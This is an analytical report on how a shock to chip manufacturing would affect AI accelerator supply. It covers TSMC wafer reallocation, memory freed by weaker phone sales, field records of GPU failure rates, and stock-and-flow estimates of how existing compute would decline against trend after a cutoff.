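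These results are upper limits because they assume that TSMC always serves AI buyers first. If TSMC instead cut every customer by the same percentage, a 30% loss of wafers would reduce AI output by 30%. TSMC might also take a middle course, cutting everyone equally and then giving AI buyers a quarter of the wafers left for phones and PCs. After a 30% loss, AI output would then be 82% of its previous level if AI's share of wafers had been 60%, and 73% if it had been 86%. Fully restoring AI output in the 60% case would take almost two-thirds of the other customers' remaining wafers.

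The rule also depends on some production lines still running. Apple's recent N3 chips all come from one site, Fab 18 in Tainan, which has 45 customers, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. An earthquake that closed the whole site would stop production of both phone chips and accelerators, leaving little capacity to reallocate.

### Would TSMC move the wafers?

Chiam and colleagues write that in 2026 TSMC gave AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, because AI chips are larger and more complex, sell for more and account for most of TSMC's growth. This is decent evidence that AI customers would be among the first supplied after a shock. But it is easier for TSMC to give them most of its new capacity than to take away wafers that another customer has booked.

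Customers have booked nearly all of the advanced wafers. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) reported in January that 3-nanometre capacity was full through 2027. By March, bookings for advanced capacity extended into 2028, according to Çıtak's *TSMC's advanced chip capacity is booked out through 2028* (2026). The contracts aren't public. Supply contracts commonly excuse late delivery after a disaster, but those clauses wouldn't determine which customers get the remaining wafers.

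Apple would be the hardest customer to displace. It spent $24 billion at TSMC in 2025, a fifth of TSMC's revenue, and for more than a decade its early orders have paid for each new process. TSMC has known those orders about three years ahead, which helps it plan new fabs. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that leaving TSMC would cost Apple $2–5 billion in redesign and testing and mean two or three years of inferior products. Apple therefore couldn't retaliate quickly if it lost wafers, but cutting its allocation would damage a relationship TSMC needs for its next processes.

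Higher wafer prices might not make Apple give up capacity either. At Epoch AI's estimate of $20,000 per N3 wafer, a 150-square-millimetre Mac processor costs roughly $60 to make, assuming 80% of the dies work. Doubling the wafer price would add about $60 to the cost of a Mac. A wafer makes six or seven Rubins, so the same increase would add about $3,000 to each, but a Rubin sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Apple and Nvidia could both pay, so the outcome would depend more on contracts and TSMC's choice than on which could bid more. Makers of cheaper devices have less room to raise prices and would probably cut their orders first.

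There are also technical obstacles, partly because N3 is a family of processes. Google's TPUv7 uses the N3E variant, Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 use N3P, and Apple's chips use several variants, including the early N3B, which has many more layers printed with extreme ultraviolet light. To switch a production line between variants, TSMC would have to change the recipe and check the results, though most of the equipment would stay the same. TSMC also needs a set of masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, for each design. It already has them for accelerators in production, so it could start making more of those fairly soon.

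A wafer that already carries half a phone processor can't become a GPU, so reallocation only helps wafers that haven't been started. With the production times given earlier (about four months in the fab and ten weeks from finished wafer to sale), the effect of a 30% loss at a 60% AI share would look roughly like this:

- For ten weeks, accelerator sales hold up, because the wafers for them are already finished.
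- For the next four months, sales are 30% lower, because the AI wafers on the destroyed lines are gone.
- After about week 27, sales return to their old level as the reallocated wafers arrive.

Even with instant and complete reallocation, the world would lose about 10% of a year's AI chip output. Each month that TSMC and its customers spent negotiating the reallocation would increase the loss by another 2.5 percentage points.

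Governments might also reserve wafers for cars or weapons. Most car chips use older processes, so protecting carmakers would take few N3 wafers, although MediaTek makes some automotive chips on N3. Carmakers would compete more with AI for capacity on older processes. *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reports that AI demand was already tightening supply there in July 2026. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the government to put military orders first, which could affect TSMC's fabs in Arizona. Political pressure could also favour AI if governments came to treat accelerators as strategic goods.

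Phone chips are moving to N2, a process that today's accelerators don't use. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 48% of N2, while Çıtak reports that it controls more than half of the early supply. N2 lines can't make Nvidia's Rubin, which is designed for N3. If a shock hit N3 in 2027, much of the capacity still serving phones would be on N2, and it would become useful to AI only as accelerators moved to that process. AMD's MI400, which uses N2 for its main compute dies, is an early example.

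### Memory freed by weaker consumer sales

Extra processor wafers don't help without memory. The component accounts included Chiam and colleagues' estimate of how much DRAM a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free. The table adds their estimates for a smaller and a larger fall, and its last column converts the freed DRAM into HBM as before.

| Fall in consumer device shipments | DRAM freed (billion gigabits) | Share of total DRAM demand | HBM from the same wafers, as a share of 2026 HBM demand |
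|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 3% | 8–11% |
| 25% | 27.7 | 7% | 20–27% |
| 50% | 55.4 | 14% | 40–53% |

Only the 50% case would make up for losing 30% of the world's HBM. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10–15% in 2026. They believed memory makers had already planned for a fall of that size, so most of the DRAM it frees already has a buyer, often a server maker.

Under the displacement rule, the outlook is better for memory than for N3. HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM demand by bits, but it takes roughly a quarter of the wafers because it needs much more area per bit. If HBM had priority for every DRAM wafer, the world could lose about three-quarters of its DRAM capacity before HBM output had to fall. This would work only if the equipment for stacking the chips survived and had spare capacity. After a fire in an HBM stacking plant, for example, extra DRAM wafers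 would not restore the lost output.

AI also needs a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Vera processor can have up to 1,536 gigabytes of it, while the two Rubin GPUs it is paired with have 576 gigabytes of HBM between them. Vera uses the low-power kind of DRAM that phones use, so memory makers could supply it to servers without first converting wafers to HBM.

The 0.7 million Rubins that a quarter of the phone wafers might yield would also need memory. Their HBM would use the same wafer area as about 5–6.5 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, and their Vera processors would need another 4.3 billion. A 10% fall in consumer shipments would free about enough for both, 9–11 billion gigabits in total. So a fall in phone and PC sales could in principle release both the processor wafers and the memory for many accelerators, but in 2026 other buyers had already claimed that memory.

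### How phone and PC makers fared in 2026

The shortages of 2026 were a mild version of this displacement, without any disaster. At the start of the year, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had ordered parts expecting phone shipments to grow by a few percent. By March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that forecasts of phone shipments would be cut to declines of more than 10%, as higher memory prices made phones more expensive.

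Apple is the best-documented case, though an unusually strong one. In July it warned that supply constraints on the iPhone, Mac and iPad would get worse (iClarified, 2026, *Apple Details Supply Constraints, Memory Costs, and Siri AI Plans*). In the quarter that ended on 26 September, the main constraint was leading-edge capacity for its own chips (Chen, 2026, *Apple says 2nm transition is easing its advanced-node chip constraints*). Revenue for the quarter still rose 12% to $114.5 billion (Parekh, 2026, *Apple's Record Quarter as the Ternus Era Unfolds*).

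Higher prices explain some of that growth, so the revenue figures can't show how many devices Apple failed to make. Apple also forecast lower profit margins for the holiday quarter because of memory costs, according to The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026). Liu (2026) was more sceptical of the company's account in *Apple's results mask uncertain demand as supply constraints ease*, citing supply chain sources who thought Apple was less sure of its sales volumes than its results presentation suggested. That would mean weak demand was holding back sales as well as a lack of chips.

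Before the launch of the iPhone 18 Pro, TSMC was even holding a surplus of about $1 billion worth of finished processors because Apple and its assemblers couldn't get enough DRAM, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*. This is compatible with Apple's complaint about leading-edge capacity if N3 wafers for its existing products were scarce while 2-nanometre chips for the new phones were plentiful. It also shows how a memory shortage can leave wafers tied up in unused phone processors when AI chips could have used them.

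Companies with less money than Apple had fewer options. Chen's July article describes chip designers that had orders but no capacity to fill them. Beebom Gadgets, a minor source, reported large increases in phone prices, that Qualcomm was considering Samsung for its next top phone processor, and that Apple had signed a preliminary deal with Intel. If these customers leave, TSMC can immediately give their N3 wafers to AI chips, but AI would already have a larger share of N3 when a shock came.

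## Field records: how often deployed accelerators fail and when they are retired

If new accelerators stop arriving, the attrition rate determines how long the existing ones last. No large operator publishes this rate, but operators do publish counts of crashes, error messages and repairs. Converted to annual rates, these counts range from less than 0.2% to more than 20%, mostly because they measure different things.

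### Interruptions, faults, deaths and retirements

An interruption stops the job an accelerator is running, but the chip may be fine and the job may restart on it within minutes. A repairable fault takes the chip or its server out of service until a technician fixes it. A permanent failure means the accelerator never works again. Retirement is the owner's choice to switch off a working chip, usually because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity. Only permanent failures and retirements reduce the installed stock. In a supply cutoff, owners would stop retiring chips, but permanent failures would rise as repair parts ran out.

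Counts of interruptions can't be reliably converted into counts of broken hardware, because the share of failures that a restart on the same hardware can resolve varies widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed training jobs, gives figures of 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Counts of machines removed from service aren't much more helpful, because operators also remove machines that are slow or look suspicious, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains in its analysis of a 504-GPU cluster.

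### Meta's training runs

The best-known record comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the job 148 times and faulty HBM interrupted it 72 times. At an annual rate, that is:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

The 220 events are interruptions, so they don't establish that 9% of H100s fail permanently each year. A chip that crashed, came back after a reset and crashed again would count twice. Some memory errors crash only the program using the faulty memory, and the GPU can then run the next one. Meta didn't report how many of the 220 events ended with a scrapped chip. Fifty-four days is also a short sample, and because new hardware often fails more at first, it may overstate the rate over a full year. However, the log leaves out chips that failed a health check between jobs, so it misses some failures.

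Meta's more recent figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 0.105 interruptions per GPU per year. HBM caused 22.9% of the interruptions and faulty GPU compute caused 7.4%. Together, these two causes give a rate of about 3% per GPU per year, compared with 9% for Llama 3.

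Part of that improvement is real, since Meta had fixed some specific causes of failure. But Meta also credits its "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolating a GPU stops it from interrupting training but also takes it out of use, so the fall in interruptions may overstate the fall in broken chips.

Projections for larger clusters also count interruptions, not just permanent GPU failures. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes, or about 0.18 failures per GPU per year. That rate is ordinary for interruptions but would be alarming if every failure permanently disabled a GPU.

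### IBM and the University of Illinois

Another widely repeated claim is that 2–5% of AI hardware fails every month. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, states that 2–5% of nodes (servers) have hardware failures each month. At that rate, a fleet would have 24–60 failures a year per 100 servers.

The number comes from IBM, which reports a lower average. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) says that about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela system crashed per month on average over two years, with a worst case of 5%. The main cause of the crashes was the baseboard that holds a server's eight GPUs. IBM had to remove the GPU system, and in most cases the vendor repaired or replaced it. If one GPU was at fault in each crash, the average rate would be about 3% of GPUs a year, and many of those GPUs returned to service. Still, IBM's experience shows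 how much a normal fleet depends on its vendor. IBM kept about 10% of its servers as a buffer so that jobs could continue while others were being repaired.

The Delta system at the University of Illinois has the most detailed error log. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 GPU errors in 855 days on 848 of Nvidia's Ampere-generation GPUs (A100s and A40s). The average is more than 30 errors per GPU per year, but about 60% of the errors were memory errors that the GPU failed to contain, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. A reset or reboot clears most kinds of error in the log.

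Very few of Delta's GPUs had serious memory faults. Six had double-bit errors, in which two bits flip in the same word of memory and the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. Four failed to replace a bad row of memory with a spare. Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced these GPUs, which would mean a loss of 0.3–0.5% a year, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The true rate was probably higher, because this estimate leaves out GPUs that failed for other reasons. Delta's A100s were also only about half utilised, while AI companies run theirs much harder.

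### Supercomputers with the same chip and different fates

Scientific supercomputers have the longest records. Two of them, Blue Waters in Illinois and Titan in Tennessee, used Nvidia's K20X GPU, and most of Blue Waters' chips came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's.

GPUs rarely failed on the Blue Waters supercomputer. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports 123 replacements among 4,228 GPUs in more than eight years. Only about a third of GPU faults required a new part, and a reboot fixed the rest. Fault counts overstated failures even more for the system's CPUs, where only 140 of 1,525 faults were real failures. Technicians at first replaced every CPU that appeared to fail, until offline tests showed that most of the removed ones still worked.

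Titan began just as well, with about one failure a week among its 18,688 GPUs. Failures began to rise in the second half of 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues trace the problem to a manufacturing defect on the card that carried the GPU (*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*). The GPU chip itself was sound, but the card was hard to repair. Heat made the defect worse, and GPUs at the top of a rack failed sooner than those lower down.

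*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016, where a failure is either of two kinds of error that often led to replacement. Failures peaked at around three and a half years of age. *GPU lifetimes on Titan supercomputer* puts the total service of all Titan's GPUs at more than 100,000 GPU-years, which implies an average failure rate of about 4% a year. The rate for the older GPUs was somewhat higher, because the total includes service by newer GPUs, which rarely failed.

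Titan's GPUs failed at more than ten times the rate of the same model in Blue Waters, and none of these papers fully explains why. A low failure rate in one data centre is therefore weak evidence about the rate in another, even for the same chip.

Summit, Titan's successor, is closer than Titan to a modern AI cluster because its V100s use HBM. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports 295 double-bit errors on 112 of Summit's 27,756 GPUs between January 2020 and May 2022. Thirty-three GPUs had more than one, and Summit's operators decommissioned 11 of the 33. The monthly count stayed roughly level, with no sign that the memory was wearing out.

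The table converts these records to annual rates.

| Record | What it counts | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Vela | Server crashes | 24% of servers |
| Titan, at its peak | Nodes lost, many later repaired with new GPUs | 23% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Interruptions from GPU and HBM faults | 9% |
| Titan, whole life | GPUs with errors that often led to replacement | About 4% |
| Meta, 2026 | Interruptions from GPU and HBM faults | About 3% |
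| Delta | GPUs with serious memory faults | 0.3–0.5% |
| Blue Waters | GPUs replaced | 0.35% |
| Summit | GPUs with double-bit memory errors | Under 0.2% |

The lowest failure rates come mostly from chips that are older or more lightly used than those that now make up most of the stock. According to *Leto*, a production study found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more than twice the memory. Current accelerators have several times as much memory as the H100s.

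### What is known about Blackwell

There is no public return rate for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's. The closest available measure is Nvidia's warranty spending, which Warranty Week (2026) tracks as a share of product sales. According to TweakTown's report of those figures, Nvidia paid $81 million in claims in 2024 and $894 million in 2025, and claims rose from 0.17% of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90% in the fourth.

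The 0.90% is a share of sales revenue, not of chips. If every claim were for a complete replacement, and making a chip cost Nvidia an illustrative 30% of its selling price, then 0.90% of sales would cover replacing about 3% of the chips sold. If most claims were for cables or minor repairs, far fewer chips would have failed. The data also combine gaming cards with data-centre products. The fivefold rise is hard to dismiss, and it fits with the move to much more complicated rack-sized systems, but we can't calculate an attrition rate from it.

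### How long owners keep working chips

The dispute over service life is mostly financial. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over five or six years. He thought the chips would be useful for only two or three.

The best evidence that accelerators have short useful lives is how quickly new ones improve. Rubin is several times as fast as Blackwell, the GPU one generation earlier. An owner with a fixed supply of electricity can therefore gain by replacing chips that still work. Resale prices fall when a new generation ships because buyers of used chips know this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, nobody would take an H100-generation chip even as a gift.

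Such retirements do happen. Oak Ridge National Laboratory shut down Titan in 2019, about two years after it finished replacing half of the machine's GPUs. By then the laboratory had Summit, which was more than seven times as fast. But Titan was almost seven years old, so it's a poor example of a two- or three-year life.

The evidence for a long service life is that some old chips have stayed in use. Blue Waters ran its K20Xs for more than eight years. Summit was still operating when Oles and colleagues published in 2024, five years after it was commissioned. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November 2025 that the first A100s, by then more than five years old, were still running at full utilisation. The rise in rents for old chips during 2026 is stronger evidence, because Nvidia wants customers to believe that its chips last and the people paying those rents have no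 such motive.

Both sides could be right about different markets. Old chips have to compete with new ones for power and space when new chips are plentiful, but when new chips are scarce, an old chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. An A100 draws about 400 watts, or 800 with its share of the data centre's other load. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 8 cents an hour, a small fraction of what A100s rent for.

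Depreciation schedules can't settle the dispute. A schedule spreads the purchase price over the years in which a company expects to use the equipment, so the same $30,000 accelerator costs $5,000 a year over six years or $10,000 a year over three. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. These changes don't show that Meta's hardware had become more durable than Amazon's. A chip can keep working for years after its book value reaches zero, and a company can write one off early while it still works.

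### What changes in a cutoff

Owners would have little reason to retire old chips if there were no newer ones to make room for. Power would be less of a constraint than it is now, because data centres built for the missing accelerators would have spare electricity. Retirements would fall close to zero, except among very old chips whose memory is too small for current models.

Repairs would become harder. Once vendors ran out of spares, operators would have to take parts from dead machines. Blue Waters already relied on used parts. Its manufacturer no longer stocked new ones, so it delivered complete racks retired by other customers, and Bode and colleagues expected these to keep the whole system running for several more years. Titan's operators were less prepared. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by the time the failures began, and although the laboratory eventually got 9,500 replacements,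 it could not replace every GPU. Some of those replacements were newly made, which would be impossible in a real cutoff.

Suppose an operator has 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and ten of the servers have one dead GPU. If every job needs complete servers, all 80 GPUs in those ten servers are out of use. Technicians can move working GPUs between servers to fill 98 of them, with six GPUs left over. This kind of salvage can't repair an accelerator whose HBM has failed, because the memory is sealed inside the package.

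The stranding problem is worse in the newest systems, where 72 GPUs share one tightly linked rack. If 4% of GPUs failed at random, about 95% of these racks would contain at least one failed GPU. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) simulated a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs that worked in groups of 64. When 0.1% of the GPUs had failed, only 94% of the cluster was usable. They propose software that lets a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs, and in their simulations it kept the loss of training speed to about 3% even at very high failure levels.

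Chips that serve finished models to users are easier to keep running. Li and colleagues built a system for Huawei's cloud that permanently removes a failed chip and resumes service in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart. If the failed chip held the only copy of part of the model, the system can sometimes run without that part. In a test on DeepSeek V3, losing one thirty-second of the model's specialised sub-networks barely reduced its accuracy.

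Operators could also give their least reliable chips less demanding jobs. After the replacements, Titan's 9,500 newer GPUs had one failure a day between them, and its 9,188 older ones had five. A job on 4,000 old GPUs would run for an average of 11 hours before a failure, compared with 57 hours on the same number of new ones. Zimmer and colleagues changed the scheduling software to give large jobs more of the reliable GPUs and to send small jobs, and those that needed no GPU, to the older part of the machine. This gets more useful work out of a failing fleet, though it doesn't extend the life of any chip.

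Running chips more gently might lower their failure rate, but the evidence is mixed. Heat was the main factor at Titan. At Summit, temperature hardly mattered, and memory errors were associated with large power swings and heavy long-term use. At Blue Waters, the failure rate stayed almost flat after GPU use dropped in 2020, so Bode and colleagues attributed the failures to age rather than load.

Running chips gently also reduces the compute they deliver. If a power limit slowed every chip by 10% and cut attrition from 6% a year to 4%, the fleet would take five years to overtake a fleet without the limit in working compute, and about eleven to overtake it in total work done. Most owners would probably accept the extra failures, unless they faced an acute problem such as Titan's overheated cards.

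Finally, an accelerator is useless if the equipment around it fails. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from Alibaba showing that 0.057% of the links between servers and their network switches fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have critical errors. If each accelerator had its own link and nobody could replace failed ones, about 0.7% of accelerators would lose their connection every year. Blue Waters also needed new memory modules for its servers, because rebooting often didn't fix the faulty ones. A failed fan there shut down a whole rack within moments. Operators could take fans, power supplies and ordinary memory from dead or less important machines. Optical parts would be harder to find, because they were already scarce in late 2026 and every AI cluster needs the same types.

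### Three attrition rates

None of the records measures attrition during a supply cutoff, so the three rates below are estimates based on them. Each rate has one component for accelerators that fail and another for working ones that operators can't use for lack of other parts. All three assume that no owner retires a working chip.

| Case | Accelerators that die | Healthy but unusable | Total per year |
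|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | Almost none | 1% |
| Middle | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| High | 9% | 3% | 12% |

The low rate is three times the 0.35% a year at Blue Waters, because H100s have about three times as many serious memory errors as A100s. It is based on the assumption that salvage provides enough of every other part, which is plausible for a well-staffed operator with many identical machines.

The middle rate is based on the 9% from Llama 3 and the assumption that a third of those faults require replacing the GPU, as at Blue Waters. That gives 3%, somewhat below Titan's lifetime average. Meta's lower figure for 2026 would give 1% by the same method, but it excludes isolated GPUs, and newer systems may be less reliable than H100s. The middle rate also includes one percentage point for broken network links and other missing parts, based loosely on Alibaba's rates.

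The high rate treats every GPU and HBM fault in the Llama 3 run as fatal and triples the losses from missing parts. That is too pessimistic for H100s as Meta runs them, but it could be right worldwide if a widespread defect appeared. If half of all accelerators failed at 20% a year, as Titan's older GPUs did, and the other half failed at the middle rate, the average would be 12%, and seven-eighths of the stock would still survive the first year.

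Attrition might also change as the stock ages. Titan's GPUs had almost no problems for more than two years, and most of the world's accelerators are younger than that. Because accelerators come in only a few models, a hidden flaw in one board or one type of memory could affect millions of chips at about the same age.

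## Stock and flow calculations: how long existing compute could bridge a cutoff

At the middle attrition rate of 4% a year, the world's accelerators would take 17 years to lose half their total computing power. That is a very long time for someone who needs only as much compute as today. But AI companies expect far more compute every year, and about eight months after a cutoff the world would have only half the amount expected by then. Both results come from a short calculation using a growth rate and an attrition rate.

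### Stock and flow in 2026

Epoch AI estimates the stock from sales. For Nvidia, it splits revenue among chip models and divides each model's share by an estimated price. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, about $23.3 billion of B300 sales at $43,000 each comes to 541,000 chips. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so that model added 1.37 million H100e. Epoch AI then converts fiscal quarters into calendar quarters, assuming steady sales within each, and adds up the chips from every designer it covers.

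Nvidia's statements about how many chips it has shipped provide a check on the largest part of the total. The weakest estimate is for Amazon's Trainium, where Epoch AI relies on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

| | Sold in the quarter (million H100e) | Sold since 2022 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.0 (2.6–3.6) | 12.6 (10.5–15.3) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 3.9 (3.2–4.7) | 16.5 (13.7–19.9) |
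| Second quarter of 2026, extrapolated | 7.6 (6.4–9.1) | 33 (27–40) |

The first two rows are sums of the chip-by-chip estimates in Epoch AI's sales records. Each range runs from the sum of the low ends of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals to the sum of the high ends. This exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because some would cancel. But the Trainium estimates, which are the least reliable, have no intervals, so the ranges leave out their uncertainty.

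The last row multiplies the first by two growth rates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026). The extrapolation treats both rates as exact, so its true range is wider than the table shows.

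An earlier fit by Epoch AI found faster growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1). That fit began in 2022, so it included the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. Individual quarters can also differ greatly from the trend. Somala and You (2026) reported in *Broadcom TPU compute shipments doubled from Q2 to Q3 2026* that Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments in a single quarter, to 2 million H100e.

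### The model

Let *F* be the current flow in H100e per year and *r* its continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth multiple. For growth of 2.6 times a year, *r* = ln 2.6 ≈ 0.96. If the flow has grown at this rate for a long time and no chips have failed, everything ever delivered adds up to:

stock = *F* ÷ *r*

With *r* at 0.96, the world's installed stock equals 1.05 years of output at the current rate. About 62% of that stock arrived in the past 12 months because each year's deliveries are much larger than the last.

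The sales records fit this well. Designers sold 3.9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of 15.6 million. The total sold by then was 16.5 million, or 1.06 years of output at that rate. Some of the agreement is luck, since growth had not been steady.

Attrition changes the formula to *F* ÷ (*r* + *d*), where *d* is the continuous attrition rate (for a yearly loss of 4%, *d* = −ln 0.96 ≈ 0.04). During steady growth, the surviving stock would be about 4% smaller than total sales with a yearly loss of 4%, and about 12% smaller with a yearly loss of 12%. At present growth rates, the error from counting retired chips is smaller than the uncertainty about sales.

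In a cutoff with an empty pipeline, the flow drops to zero and only attrition remains. After *t* years:

- Surviving stock = starting stock × exp(−*dt*)
- Stock on the old trend = starting stock × exp(*rt*)
- Gap to trend = exp(−(*r* + *d*)*t*)

The gap to trend is the first line divided by the second. After exactly one year, this is the surviving share divided by the growth multiple, so no logarithms are needed.

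Suppose a cutoff began in mid-2026 and attrition was 9% a year, the pessimistic rate from Meta's Llama 3 run. The stock would fall from 33 million H100e to 30 million after a year, and would take more than seven years to halve. That 30 million would be 35% of the 86 million the world would have had on trend. Even if no chip failed, compute would be half of trend after about nine months.

The table repeats the calculation for the attrition rates derived from the field records, again with growth of 2.6 times a year.

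| Attrition per year | Time for the stock to halve | Time until compute is half of trend | Share of trend after 1 year | Share of trend after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 8.7 months | 38% | 15% |
| 1% | 69 years | 8.6 months | 38% | 14% |
| 4% | 17 years | 8.3 months | 37% | 14% |
| 9% | 7.4 years | 7.9 months | 35% | 12% |
| 12% | 5.4 years | 7.7 months | 34% | 11% |

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so given what happened with Titan, the 69-year figure isn't a realistic estimate. The table still shows that raising attrition from 1% to 12% makes the stock halve decades sooner, but makes it fall to half its trend level less than a month sooner.

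The starting stock doesn't affect the percentage gap to trend, so the world would be at the same percentage of trend a year later whether it had 27 million or 40 million H100e in mid-2026. An error in the growth rate would matter much more. The interval around Epoch AI's older estimate runs from 2.7x to 4.1x per year. With no attrition, growth rates in that range would mean the stock fell to half of trend after about six to eight and a half months.

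### Would growth have slowed anyway?

The trend is only a projection, and there are good reasons to doubt it would have continued. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. The largest cloud companies had been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. Since chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, that spending growth supports a two- to threefold increase in capacity each year. But spending can't keep rising at that pace for long without a much larger economy.

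Epoch AI also sees signs that growth in quarterly additions has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by July 2026. By the performance estimates used earlier, each Rubin is worth almost nine H100e, so growth could pick up once it ships in volume.

Slower growth makes a cutoff look less severe. This table keeps attrition at 4%.

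| Yearly growth of the stock without a cutoff | Time until compute is half of trend | Share of trend after 1 year | Share of trend after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5.8 months | 24% | 6% |
| 3.3 times | 6.7 months | 29% | 8% |
| 2.6 times | 8.3 months | 37% | 14% |
| 2 times | 11 months | 48% | 23% |
| 1.5 times | 19 months | 64% | 41% |
| 1.25 times | 32 months | 77% | 59% |

The lower rows require a much sharper change than they seem to. In mid-2026, factories were delivering about 31 million H100e a year. If deliveries stayed at that rate, the total sold would still nearly double within a year, from 33 million to 64 million. For the stock to grow only 1.5 times that year, deliveries would have to fall to about half that rate.

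So the objection makes little difference in the first year. After 12 months, a cutoff would still leave the world with roughly half the compute it would otherwise have had. Assuming 4% attrition and that output without a cutoff would have stayed at the mid-2026 rate, the share is 51%, compared with 37% on the full trend. If buyers would instead have kept spending the same amount while chips became 30% more cost-effective a year, it is 47%.

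Over longer periods, the assumed trend matters far more. After three years, compute would be at 5% of the level it would have reached by growing 2.6 times a year, but at 25% of the level it would have reached with constant output. The 5% figure assumes that the world would have multiplied its compute almost eighteenfold, which would need a great deal of money, electricity and factory space that nobody has yet committed. Estimates of the gap beyond the first year or two should therefore come with a stated growth path, preferably more than one.

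Fast growth also makes a short outage easier to recover from. Suppose all deliveries stop for three months, then return to the level they would have reached without the outage, and nobody makes up the lost production. The world would be missing about 9 million H100e, which is 21% of the stock expected on trend when deliveries resume but only 8% a year later, because so many new chips would have arrived. This is a best case for an outage without catch-up production, since a damaged factory network probably wouldn't return to its old growth path that quickly.

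### Chips sold but not yet running

The pipeline is never empty when a cutoff begins, although the calculations so far assume it is. Some of it consists of accelerators that designers have already sold but nobody has switched on yet. These are included in the 33 million.

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of that was running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two. There is little evidence on how long this delay is. CoreWeave, a neocloud, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chip, well before it reaches a cloud company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a lag of several months for chips that go to OpenAI.

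If the same delays applied in mid-2026, about 7 million H100e would have been waiting to come online with a lag of one quarter, or more than 12 million with a lag of two. These chips would keep coming online after a cutoff, so running compute would stay on its old trend for three to six months. At 4% attrition, it would reach half of that trend 11 to 14 months after sales stopped, instead of eight months. Customers might notice rising prices long before any shortfall in working machines.

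Some of these chips are waiting for a building or a power connection. Leaving new accelerators in a warehouse is normally an expensive mistake because they lose value, but in a cutoff they would be a useful reserve if the company could still finish its data centre. It might not be able to if the transformers, cooling equipment and optical parts it needs come from the same disrupted factories.

### Wafers, memory and inventories

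The other part of the pipeline consists of chips that have not yet been sold. Based on the production times given earlier, the accelerators that will be sold over the next five or six months already exist as partly finished wafers, untested dies, or packages awaiting final checks.

If manufacturers could finish six months of output at the mid-2026 rate, they would add about 16 million H100e to the 33 million already sold. At 4% attrition, compute would be at 55% of trend after a year instead of 37%, and would fall to half of trend after 13 months instead of eight.

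The difference is much larger for someone who only wants to keep today's level of compute. The stock would first rise to nearly 49 million H100e. With 4% attrition, it would not fall back to 33 million until almost ten years after the cutoff, and even with 12% attrition that would take about three years. Six months of production can offset years of failures because production is so large compared with the stock.

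Sixteen million may be too low if everything in progress can be finished. Companies had been starting more wafers each month, so the wafers in progress would yield more chips than six months of sales at the current rate. If they had all reached buyers on the old growth path, they would have added about 20 million.

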